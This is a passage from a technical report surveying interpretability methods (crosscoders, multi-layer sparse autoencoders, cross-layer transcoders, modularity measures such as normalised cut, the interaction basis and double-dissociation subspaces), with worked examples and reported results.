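Later layers may also have to strengthen a feature. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) cite earlier measurements showing that the stream vector's length grew exponentially with depth in several families of models, and they found the same in their own research model. Each block rescales the stream before reading it. A feature of size 2 is a fifth of a stream of length 10 but only a fiftieth of a stream of length 100, so later blocks must write the feature again to keep it readable. A separate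 dictionary at each layer then counts every repetition as a new feature.

### Crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues' remedy is to train one dictionary on all the layers together. Their crosscoder gives each feature a single activation, computed from every layer, and uses it to reconstruct every layer:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\, h_\ell + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f + b^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

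Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \lVert h_\ell - \hat h_\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \lVert w_i^\ell \rVert.$$

A feature that spans layers is a set of directions, one per layer, that share one activation. It counts as the same feature at two layers if it is active on the same inputs, even if its directions at those layers differ. Like Mayer's cut activation space, this definition combines values from different depths, but it uses every layer and so includes far more values than a minimal cut.

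The penalty affects which features the crosscoder finds. Lindsey and colleagues sum the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors across layers, so the penalty is four times as large for a feature with vectors of length 1 at four layers as for a feature with one such vector at a single layer. If the penalty used the length of the four vectors joined end to end, it would be only $\sqrt{4} = 2$ times as large. Using the sum makes the loss comparable with that of separate autoencoders and is better at revealing features specific to one layer.

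On an 18-layer language model, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of features. Much of the content of the separate dictionaries was therefore redundant. However, the crosscoder needed about twice as much training computation to reach the same loss, at least for large training runs. It also needed far fewer active features to describe the whole model with a given accuracy. Part of this gain comes from how features are counted, since a feature that is active in every layer counts 18 times in the separate dictionaries and once in the crosscoder.

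Most features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often so gradually that they were still substantial at most layers. Their directions were more stable than chance would predict, but they drifted even across layers where the feature remained strong, so the network changes features as well as carrying them forward in the residual stream.

Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP block and on the block's output. Some features appeared only before the block, some only in its output, and some in both. Those in both often had quite different directions in each, which suggests that MLP blocks relay many features along a new direction and that this is one cause of the drift.

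These results don't show how many layers a feature naturally spans. When Lindsey and colleagues restricted each feature to a window of consecutive layers, the loss changed almost linearly as the window grew from one layer to all 18, with no obvious best size. A gradual rise in a feature's strength doesn't establish cross-layer superposition either, because one layer might compute the feature and the next amplify it. Lindsey and colleagues describe all these results as preliminary.

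### One direction at every layer

A crosscoder cannot show a feature switching on and off as a token passes through the network, because the feature has only one activation per token. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a single ordinary autoencoder on residual stream vectors from every layer, treating each vector as a separate example. Each feature in their dictionary is one direction with its own activation at each layer.

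They expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on. To test this, they turned the activations of feature $j$ on token $t$ into a probability distribution over layers,

$$P(\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{f_j(h_{t,\ell})}{\sum_k f_j(h_{t,k})},$$

and measured the variance of the layer number. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 3 for one token and only at layer 9 for another. The variance is 0 for each token and 9 for the two together. If the feature were equally active at every layer from 3 to 9 on both tokens, the variance would be 4 either way.

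The real features were much closer to the case with variances of 0 and 9. In eight language models, the variance for a single feature over many tokens was 54 to 88 per cent of the variance for all features together. For a single token, it was only about 1 to 10 per cent of the feature's variance over many tokens. The same feature is active at many layers over a large body of text, but usually at only a few layers for any one token.

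This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which a network writes a feature once and keeps it in place. Drift may explain the evidence, since a feature that changes direction between layers would show up as several entries. Lawson and colleagues tested for this with a tuned lens, a set of learned maps that translate each layer's activations into a form closer to the last layer's. With the lens, features spread over somewhat more layers for a single token, but the overall pattern remained. However, a tuned lens applies the same map to every feature at a layer, so it may not undo drift that differs from feature to feature. The autoencoder also kept only the 32 strongest features for each vector, so a feature could drop out at a layer just because others there were stronger.

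The result is also a problem for crosscoders. In a crosscoder, a feature's relative strength across layers depends only on its decoder vectors, so it is the same for every token. If a property appears at layer 3 for one token and at layer 9 for another, the crosscoder must use at least two entries or describe one of the tokens badly. Lawson and colleagues tried such a joint design and abandoned it, partly because it could not show how information moved between layers. They also doubted that one set of features should cover a whole position, since early layers mostly represent the token itself and later ones may represent the surrounding text.

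### Cross-layer transcoders

The autoencoders and crosscoders above describe what the activations contain, but not how an MLP block turns its input into its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). Their transcoder is a wider, sparser substitute for an MLP block, trained to predict the block's output from its input. Each of its features reads from the residual stream and writes to it, so a researcher can calculate how strongly one feature feeds into another without following the signal through thousands of neurons.

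Ameisen and colleagues extended this to several layers. Their cross-layer transcoder computes features from the stream $h_\ell$ at each layer and predicts the output $y_\ell$ of that layer's MLP block from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$f^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}\, h_\ell), \qquad \hat y_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f^k.$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Here, a feature reads along one direction at a particular layer and writes to that layer and every later one, with its own direction for each. If a network writes the same thing at ten layers, one feature can account for all ten.

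The correct continuation of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" is "Denmark". Separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features at layer 1. For one prompt of this type, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. For another prompt, the cross-layer transcoder could trace 61 per cent of the influence on the prediction back to the input tokens, and the separate ones 37 per cent.

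The cross-layer transcoder is still a rough substitute for the original MLP blocks. For an 18-layer model, the largest version had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP blocks with it, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model had completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a version with 30 million features had an error of 21.7 per cent with 235 active per token.

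To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the errors back as constants and freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling. These corrections make the output match the original exactly, so the match is no evidence that the mechanism is the same. They tested the mechanism by ablating features on 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in their graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. In a broader test, they compared how the original and the substitute responded to the same disturbance. The responses were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

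Freezing attention also hides why the model attends where it does. Elhage and colleagues had traced induction through pairs of heads, but in one case of induction the graph shows only which earlier word the prediction came from, not how the model found that word.

Features can be narrower than expected. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries tended to produce more specific features, so the researchers often grouped related ones by hand. Training one dictionary over all layers removes some duplicates, but it does not determine how general a feature should be.

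Other groups have since adopted cross-layer transcoders. Neuronpedia, an interpretability platform, announced openly available ones for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma on its blog, *The Residual Stream*. *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026) applied the method to ESM2, a model of protein sequences, and recovered 82 to 89 per cent of the model's original performance. That figure measures only performance, and a transcoder that performs well could still compute its outputs differently from the original model.

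### When a shortcut hides a step

In the Copenhagen example, the cross-layer graph had shorter paths but left out an interaction that appeared in the graph from separate transcoders. In that graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforced each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if this interaction also occurs in the model, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful to the mechanism.

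*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the same fault in a network with a known mechanism. The network takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and decides whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Its first layer has four neurons,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

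Each pair that differs switches on exactly one of the four first-layer neurons, with value 1. The second layer adds the four values, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it outputs 1 only if both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each activated for one of the four input combinations whose answer is yes, and wrote the final answer directly. In the real network, the second layer computes that answer from the first layer's results, a step that separate transcoders captured.

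The difference would matter on inputs outside the training set. A one-step substitute could sum $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ and three similar features, one for each combination. It agrees with the network on all 16 inputs, but if $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 0$, the network outputs 1 and the substitute outputs 0.

The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. Ameisen and colleagues base it on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one. A feature that writes to four layers with vectors of length 1 therefore has a combined length of 2, whereas four separate features would have a total of 4. Their penalty also levels off for strongly active features, so additional vectors increase it even less. Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder penalty adds up the lengths of the individual vectors, which would remove the advantage of combining them in one feature. But in an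 informal trial on Qwen 3, a change of this kind made little difference to how evenly the active features were spread across the layers.

Real language models show signs of the same problem. A cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, almost all the influence in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers.

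The two methods also gave different explanations of how Gemma reproduces the MIT software licence, which contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". With separate transcoders, the explanation combined general features for lists of present-tense verbs with a few memorised details. Suppressing those general features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no matching features, and its graph suggested pure memorisation.

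The intervention shows that the verb features can affect the prediction, which is hard to reconcile with a graph that leaves them out. This doesn't prove the cross-layer account wrong, because nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma, and two different teams trained the transcoders, so some of the differences may come from the training. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed their 18-layer model, cross-layer and separate transcoders matched its responses about equally well, though errors grew slightly faster over several layers with separate transcoders. So separate transcoders are not generally more faithful, even though they are less prone to this kind of shortcut.

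### Features of the activations and features of the model

Some critics think the problem starts earlier, when researchers learn a dictionary of features from one layer's activations in isolation. The dictionary describes those activations economically, but the network's later computations may rely on different features.

Activations contain structure from the data that the network never uses. For example, a network might receive two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treat them independently. If every training example happens to lie on a complicated curve, the activations will trace out that curve. A dictionary may then assign features to segments of the curve, although nothing in the network depends on it.

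The dictionary may also divide a real structure in the wrong places. Suppose the activations follow a curve in ten dimensions. An autoencoder with 500 entries might cover the curve with 500 short segments, while the network's later layers use 100 directions that distinguish points finely on some parts of the curve and coarsely on others. The activations alone don't show which parts need the finer distinctions.

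Composed features are a further difficulty. Consider a layer that represents red and blue squares and circles. Let $r$, $b$, $s$ and $c$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for red, blue, square and circle, so that a red square produces $h = r + s$. Two dictionaries, each with four entries, reconstruct every case exactly:

| | Separate properties | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | red, blue, square, circle | red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle |
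| Active for a red square | red, square | red square |
| Sparsity cost | $1 + 1 = 2$ | $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ |

The sparsity penalty for the combination is $\sqrt{2}$, the length of $r + s$. The dictionary of combinations therefore has the lower penalty in sparse training, whichever dictionary the network uses.

Two networks can have identical activations at a layer but use them differently later. One might contain neurons that compute functions like $r \cdot h$, which responds to red objects of either shape, and so use colour and shape separately. The other might use combinations of the two, through neurons that compute functions like $\mathrm{ReLU}(r \cdot h + s \cdot h - 1)$, which responds only to red squares. A method that uses only the layer's activations therefore can't determine whether the right dictionary has separate features for colour and shape or a feature for each combination.

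Autoencoders do not always learn a separate entry for each combination of properties. Listing ten colours and ten shapes separately takes 20 entries, while listing their combinations takes 100, so a dictionary of 20 could not have an entry for every combination. But the result would then depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose rather than on how the network uses the activations.

The last objection concerns computations that need several neurons. Suppose ten neurons together approximate $x^2$, and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of their activations. Only one direction in their ten-dimensional space matters, and an autoencoder trained on those activations will probably miss it. In a case this small, a researcher could find the direction from the output weights. But a large MLP block might use 40,000 neurons to compute 80,000 such functions, each relying on ten neurons,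 so the functions would have to share neurons. Many dictionary entries learned from that block could be by-products of the approximation, even if they look meaningful because they are active on related inputs.

### Can later layers settle the question?

A layer's activations contain all the information the prediction needs if the layer is a complete cut, as the residual stream at all positions is. Defenders of single-layer analysis cite this in its favor, but the raw list of neuron activations contains the same information, without any reconstruction error, and explains very little.

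A better reply is that researchers can intervene on a feature and see whether the network uses it. In the curve example, if they moved the activation off the curve, the output would respond to the changes in $x$ and $y$ but not to whether the point still lay on the curve. The test would therefore show that the network does not use the curve. Interventions are worse at distinguishing a correct feature from a nearly correct one, since a slightly wrong direction can produce almost the same effect.

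A researcher looking only for recognisable concepts may also not care which dictionary is correct. Entries for "red square" and "red circle" still reveal that the network represents colour and shape, and adding up their effects on a later feature gives the effect of "red". The critics reply that this addition already uses the later layers, and that working out which features those layers use is the whole task of decomposing a network.

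They do not claim to have shown that single-layer analysis must fail. They consider plain transcoders and crosscoders a step in the right direction, but concede that these methods share some of the same faults. If an MLP block only rotates the plane that contains the curve, a crosscoder trained on activations from before and after the block will still find the curve's segments, and so will a transcoder that predicts the rotated output. If colour and shape remain perpendicular at every layer, the dictionary of combinations is also sparser at every layer. Transcoders do better with the ten neurons that approximate $x^2$, because they reconstruct the block's output rather than its internal activations, but they may still need many features for that one function.

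Using more layers therefore helps only if the training objective accounts for how later layers use the activations. In the $x^2$ example, the output is a weighted sum of the ten activations, so its gradient with respect to them equals those weights for every input and gives the direction that affects the output. Researchers who tried to train sparse decompositions with similar gradient-based measures found the training brittle.

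## The case for modules found after training

A dictionary can contain millions of features, and researchers still have to explain how they work together. Some therefore look for modules, groups of units that interact strongly with each other and weakly with everything else. Developers define a branch or an expert before training, but a module found after training can lie anywhere in the network and might consist of a few neurons from each of several layers.

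Weak interaction is useful because it lets people study one group at a time. Suppose a network's state were 20 on/off switches. A full description would generally have to cover all $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million. If the switches formed two groups of ten that never affected each other, $2^{10} + 2^{10} = 2{,}048$ combinations would be enough. For a related reason, Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, wants to understand networks as computer programs with several steps, which seems to require parts independent enough to act as subroutines.

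Modules come from a partition of the neurons, so Mayer's argument about separators does not apply to them. A layer is not a module in this sense, because neurons in the same layer have no direct connections to each other (Filan, Hod and colleagues, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, 2020).

### Scoring a partition

Filan and colleagues looked for modules using only the weights. They treat the network as a graph without arrows, in which the strength $A_{ij}$ of the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$ is the absolute value of the weight between them. For a group of neurons $X$, let $W(X, \bar X)$ be the total strength of the connections between $X$ and the rest of the network. The volume $\mathrm{vol}(X)$ adds up the strengths of all the connections of each neuron in $X$, so a connection inside the group counts twice, once from each end. The normalised cut of a partition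 into $k$ groups is

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1, \ldots, X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

This formula scores a partition rather than a separator, despite its name. Each term is the share of a group's volume that leads outside the group, so a low score means the groups are fairly self-contained. Without the division by volume, the best partition would often split off one weakly connected neuron.

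Take a network with inputs $x_1, x_2$, hidden neurons $a_1, a_2$ and outputs $y_1, y_2$. The connections $x_1$–$a_1$, $a_1$–$y_1$, $x_2$–$a_2$ and $a_2$–$y_2$ have strength 4, and the other four have strength 1. The group $\{x_1, a_1, y_1\}$ has volume $5 + 10 + 5 = 20$, and all four weak connections lead out of it. The other group, $\{x_2, a_2, y_2\}$, has the same numbers, so

$$\text{n-cut} = \frac{4}{20} + \frac{4}{20} = 0.4.$$

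Separating the inputs from the other four neurons gives $\frac{10}{10} + \frac{10}{30} \approx 1.33$, which is much worse.

Nobody can try every partition of a large network, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, a standard method that finds a good partition without guaranteeing the best one. It starts from the matrix $L = I - D^{-1}A$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total connection strength. The $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues give each neuron $k$ coordinates, and the method groups neurons whose coordinates are close together. In the example, with the neurons in the order $x_1, a_1, y_1, x_2, a_2, y_2$, the first two eigenvectors are

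$$(1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) \quad\text{and}\quad (1, 1, 1, -1, -1, -1),$$

with eigenvalues 0 and 0.4. Every neuron in the first group therefore has coordinates $(1, 1)$, every neuron in the second has $(1, -1)$, and the method recovers both groups exactly.

### How modular are trained networks?

Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to classify small images, then pruned 90 per cent of each network's weights and clustered its neurons into four groups. Because a sparse network may be easy to divide even if training has not organised it, they shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times as a control and clustered every shuffled version. They also repeated the experiment with dropout, which sets random neurons to zero during training. The table shows the average normalised cut for ten networks of each kind.

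| Images | Dropout | Trained | Shuffled | Networks that beat all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | no | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST (digits) | yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | no | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | no | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

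With four groups, a score of 2 means that, on average, half of a group's volume leads outside it. Even the best average in the table, 1.73, corresponds to 43 per cent. Filan and colleagues call the networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Untrained networks scored between 2.3 and 2.45, so much of the improvement came from sparsity, which the shuffled networks share. Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout were less modular than all of their shuffled versions.

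Dropout made the networks more modular, although one might expect the opposite, since it discourages neurons from relying on only a few others.

Filan and colleagues ran a further experiment that makes it harder to interpret the clusters as subroutines. They trained networks on 3,000 images of random noise with random labels. The ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and after pruning all ten were more modular than their shuffles, with an average score of 1.88. They were as modular as the networks trained on clothing images without dropout, even though random labels have no subtasks for a module to perform. When the training set was too large to memorise, pruned networks were no more modular than their shuffles. The clusters thus seem to come from fitting the data, whether or not the data have any structure.

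### Do the clusters have functions?

In 2021, Shlomi Hod, Filan and others tested whether the clusters were important and coherent, in work that became part of Filan's thesis. They called a group of neurons important if removing it made the network perform worse, and coherent if its neurons responded consistently to the same features of the input. They measured coherence with feature visualisation, the technique Mayer had suggested for cuts. For a fair comparison, they split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with random groups of the same size from the same layer.

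Filan reports that clustering found important and coherent groups, but that some groups were neither. In VGG image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, groups based on activations instead of weights ranked among the most coherent more often than chance would predict, a statistically significant trend over five networks. But each comparison used neurons from only one layer. It could show that part of a group had a function, but not that the parts in different layers worked together, which would distinguish a module from a set of similar neurons.

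### Different weights, same function

A more basic objection is that the weights between neurons may be the wrong thing to cluster. Suppose the hidden neurons in the six-neuron example use ReLU. If we multiply the weights into $a_1$ by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10, the network computes the same function. But the normalised cut of the original partition rises from 0.40 to 0.56, while that of the partition into $\{x_1, x_2, a_1\}$ and $\{a_2, y_1, y_2\}$ falls from 1.00 to 0.41, which makes it the better of the two.

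Developers often penalise large weights in training, which would discourage such a lopsided scaling. But other changes keep the overall size of the weights the same. For instance, an attention head multiplies its input by one matrix and the result by another, and only the product of the two matrices affects the output. We can insert a rotation after the first matrix and undo it in the second without changing the output or the overall size of either matrix.

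Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this freedom degeneracy and identify three sources of it beyond such built-in redundancies:

- **Dependent activations.** If $a_3 = a_1 + a_2$ on all the training data, a later neuron can read $2a_3$ or $2a_1 + 2a_2$ with the same result. The weight graph would link it to one neuron in the first case and to two in the second.
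- **Directions without effect.** The activations may vary along a direction that does not affect the output, so weights that only change the activations along it are free to vary.
- **Synchronised neurons.** If several ReLU neurons are always on or off together, the nonlinearity treats them as a block, and weights can be mixed within the block.

Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning, also suggests a reason to expect modules. It predicts that training favours solutions near many other weight settings with the same loss. Suppose two weights are both zero and the loss is $w_1^2 w_2^2$. Changing either weight alone leaves the loss at zero, but changing both raises it, so the zero-loss settings form a cross. If the loss depended on neither weight, every setting in the plane would have the same loss. When two modules do not interact, a change that preserves the loss in one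 cannot interfere with such a change in the other, so separate modules allow more settings with the same loss.

Bushnaq and colleagues present this as a heuristic argument that holds when all else is equal. It leaves out free changes that involve weights between modules, and there might be many more non-modular solutions. The networks trained by Filan and colleagues don't show a strong tendency towards modules, although their measure could have missed modules that don't line up with neurons.

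The same reasoning leads to a different way of scoring partitions. If $\epsilon$ is the largest change in loss we are willing to ignore, a connection of strength $w$ between two modules counts as roughly $\log(w/\sqrt{\epsilon})$, and anything weaker than $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ counts as zero. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, one connection of strength 1 counts as much as two connections of strength 0.1, if those two carry independent information. In the numerator of the normalised cut, the stronger connection would count five times as much as the two weaker ones combined.

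### Choosing the coordinates before the groups

One response to degeneracy is to divide the parameters themselves into pieces. Another is to describe the activations in coordinates that do not depend on the arbitrary choice of weights, and only then look for modules. The basis of independent functions that Bushnaq suggested in his 2022 comment on Mayer's post is a version of this. He was trying out orthogonality as the measure of independence. Two functions $f$ and $g$ are orthogonal if their product averages to zero over the data,

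$$\langle f, g\rangle = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} f(x)\,g(x) = 0.$$

Describing a layer in a basis of orthogonal functions, instead of by its neurons, may prevent redundancy and cancellation from distorting measures of modularity. For example, let $p$ and $q$ be orthogonal functions, each with an average square of 1, and suppose one neuron computes $f_1 = p + q$ and another computes $f_2 = q$. If the next layer depends only on $f_1 - f_2$, the weight graph has two connections of equal strength. But $q$ cancels, so in the basis $\{p, q\}$ there is only one connection, from $p$.

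Orthogonality alone does not determine this basis, because the functions $(p+q)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(p-q)/\sqrt{2}$ are also orthogonal, and in that basis the next layer again has two connections. The interaction basis method of Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues also uses gradients to choose the basis. It first rotates and rescales the activations to make them orthogonal and equally large, and drops directions that hardly vary. It then rotates them again to line up with the directions that most affect later layers, and drops those with no effect. In the example, the second step would pick out $p$ and discard $q$.

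Replacing a layer's activations $f$ by $Rf$ and the next weights $W$ by $WR^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $R$, leaves this basis unchanged, apart from signs and some special cases in which two directions matter equally. Rescaling $a_1$ would therefore no longer alter the result. The derivation assumes that activations and gradients are statistically independent and that layers can be treated separately. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues acknowledge that these are strong assumptions.

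### What the interaction basis found

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a version that takes less computation and uses the effect on the next layer instead of the final output. To apply it to a transformer, they joined the residual stream to the activations of the component running alongside it, so that each step depended only on the one before. In this report's terms, they analysed a series of complete cuts. They then built a graph of how strongly each direction affected those in the next layer and clustered it using the logarithms of these strengths.

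They compared the new basis with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most and ignores their effects. The new basis did best on small fully connected networks that classified CIFAR-10 images. In every layer of all five networks, it needed fewer connections than PCA to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. In the network they examined most closely, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough.

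The basis also isolated a single direction in each layer that distinguished animals from vehicles. When Bushnaq and colleagues set its value to the average for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. The rise shows that the later layers use the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles, but it isn't an improvement in the ordinary sense, because the intervention gives the network part of the answer.

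The second test used small transformers trained to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Such networks typically represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so each frequency could form its own module. The modules mostly matched the frequencies in one of five networks, but Bushnaq and colleagues chose that network because it was the simplest, and they adjusted the clustering for it. The results for the other four were less clear, and they conclude that their way of finding modules is not reliable. The new basis always needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer, but across the MLP it needed fewer in only three of the five networks.

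In GPT-2 small, the first four directions of the new basis tracked a token's position in the text, and most of the rest had no clear meaning. Researchers could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the connections with a tolerable loss in performance, but they could do nearly as well with PCA. The remaining connections across the attention and MLP layers were still too dense to interpret. In TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model, the new basis consistently needed fewer connections than PCA. Bushnaq and colleagues still judge that the method in its current form does not work for large language models.

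This is not strong evidence that language models lack modules. The basis can have no more directions than the layer has dimensions, so if the model uses superposition, some features will not have their own direction. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this limit to test the simpler possibility first. They also found that features from sparse autoencoders, which do not have this limit, were easier to interpret. But anyone who claims that language models have modules of this kind still needs a method that finds them.

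### Modules without specialised neurons

A researcher who already has two functions in mind can ask a narrower question, namely whether the network keeps them apart. In neuroscience, the standard evidence is a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs only one ability and damage to another region impairs only a second. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such dissociations in artificial networks at three levels:

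- **Neurons:** each function has its own neurons.
- **Rotated subspaces:** the functions share neurons, but a rotation of the activation space separates them into perpendicular subspaces.
- **Linear subspaces:** only a more general invertible map separates them, and the subspaces need not be perpendicular. The method limits how unevenly this map may stretch the space.

Each level includes the one above it. At every level, the method divides the transformed activations into a part for function $A$, a part for function $B$ and a remainder.

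Their clearest results come from recurrent networks, which update a hidden state of 256 neurons at each time step. To test a subspace, Saha and colleagues set it to zero at every step and measured accuracy on both tasks. Let $s_i$ be the drop on task $i$ when they remove the subspace for that task, and $c_i$ the drop when they remove the other one. The double-dissociation index is

$$\text{DDI} = \min(s_1, s_2) - \max(c_1, c_2),$$

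or zero if this difference is negative.

One set of networks received inputs representing moving coloured dots and had to report either the motion or the colour. Accuracy was normally 87.2 per cent on both tasks. Without the motion subspace, it fell to 50.8 per cent for motion and 83.6 per cent for colour. Without the colour subspace, it fell to 84.6 per cent for motion and 55.8 per cent for colour. The index is the smaller intended drop (0.314) minus the larger unintended drop (0.036), or about 0.28. Since guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, the index could hardly exceed 0.37 here. Only the general linear map scored this high, while neurons and rotations scored close to zero.

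Other networks learned 11 tasks at once. Saha and colleagues compared two of these tasks that have no computation in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. They trained some networks with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others with tanh, which keeps every activation between −1 and 1.

| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
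| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, 74 per cent of neurons specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with 30 per cent in the tanh networks. The activation space of the tanh networks does contain separable parts, but anyone looking only at neurons would conclude that these networks were not modular. The softplus column also shows that the search for subspaces is imperfect. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map must score at least as high as the best rotation, but the search found a linear map that scored 0.70 and a rotation that scored 0.73.

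A flexible enough map might create a separation that the network doesn't have. This is a serious worry for linear subspaces, because the effect of removing one depends on the choice of the others. For example, removing the component along $(1, 0)$ from the point $(1, 1)$ leaves $(0, 1)$ if the other basis direction is $(0, 1)$. If the other direction is $(1, 1)$, the point has no component along $(1, 0)$, so the removal changes nothing.

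Saha and colleagues checked for this in the networks that judged motion and colour. The real maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers and 0.0009 for maps that stretched the space by the same amounts but in random directions. In the networks with 11 tasks, pairs of tasks that share part of their computation never scored above about 0.05, even with the most favourable settings. The method therefore doesn't produce a dissociation for every pair of tasks.

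The separation isn't complete, though. Removing the remainder in the motion and colour networks lowered accuracy on both tasks to about 72 per cent, so both functions also rely on something outside their own subspaces. A description of the two subspaces would leave out this shared part.

### Information that a network holds and information it uses

Saha and colleagues also report separate subspaces for content and style in image models, and for syntax and meaning in language models. The experiments tested whether inputs that share a property lie close together in the matching subspace. They did not remove anything from the models, although the paper's abstract describes the subspaces as dissociating under ablation.

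The image test set contained 100 scenes in 100 artistic styles. In the image model Swin-Base, with a general linear map, an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 16.1 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content subspace did. The ratio was 7.2 with a rotation and 1.1 with groups of neurons, so single neurons hardly separated style from content. In ResNets, another family of image models, even the general linear map barely separated the two.

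The language results followed a similar pattern. For GPT-2 XL, Saha and colleagues compared how accurately the syntax and meaning subspaces found sentences with the same grammatical structure. The syntax subspace's advantage, as a share of its own accuracy, was zero for neurons, 0.85 after a rotation and 0.95 after a linear map. The meaning subspace's advantage at finding paraphrases, measured the same way, was zero, 0.48 and 0.79 respectively.

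These results show that the two kinds of information are separable in the models, but not that the models use them separately. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues found single directions that tracked the strength of the motion and colour signals, each accounting for about 77 per cent of the variance. But removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a per cent.

These subspaces also differ in scope from the modules that Filan and colleagues were looking for. Most of the image and language tests used only the layer before the output, so even a successful ablation there would divide one layer's activation space without tracing a module through the network. Saha and colleagues suggest such an ablation as a next step, removing the content subspace from an image model to check whether the model stops recognising objects but can still judge textures.

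## The case for dividing the parameters instead of the activations

Saha and colleagues looked for subspaces that divide a network's activations, which are the results of its computation. The weights carry out that computation, so some researchers try to divide the weights instead. They hope to find parts that don't have to match the architecture's neurons, heads and layers. Neurons and heads often have several functions, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that edits to single layers suggest a layer is too coarse a unit.

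In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object to transcoders because they are a different kind of network from the one they replace. A transcoder is wider and often uses a different nonlinear function, so it can compute things in ways that the original cannot. Dividing the original weights into pieces that add up to them avoids this problem, because the sum of any selection of pieces is a possible setting of the same network's weights.

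Different weights can give the same function, but the built-in kinds of this degeneracy do little harm when we split the weights. If we insert a rotation after one matrix and undo it in the next, every piece of the first matrix rotates along with it. Removing a piece then has the same effect on the output as before, so a good split of the original network gives an equally good split of the rotated one.

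### Splitting one matrix

Here is a small weight matrix as a sum of two pieces:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

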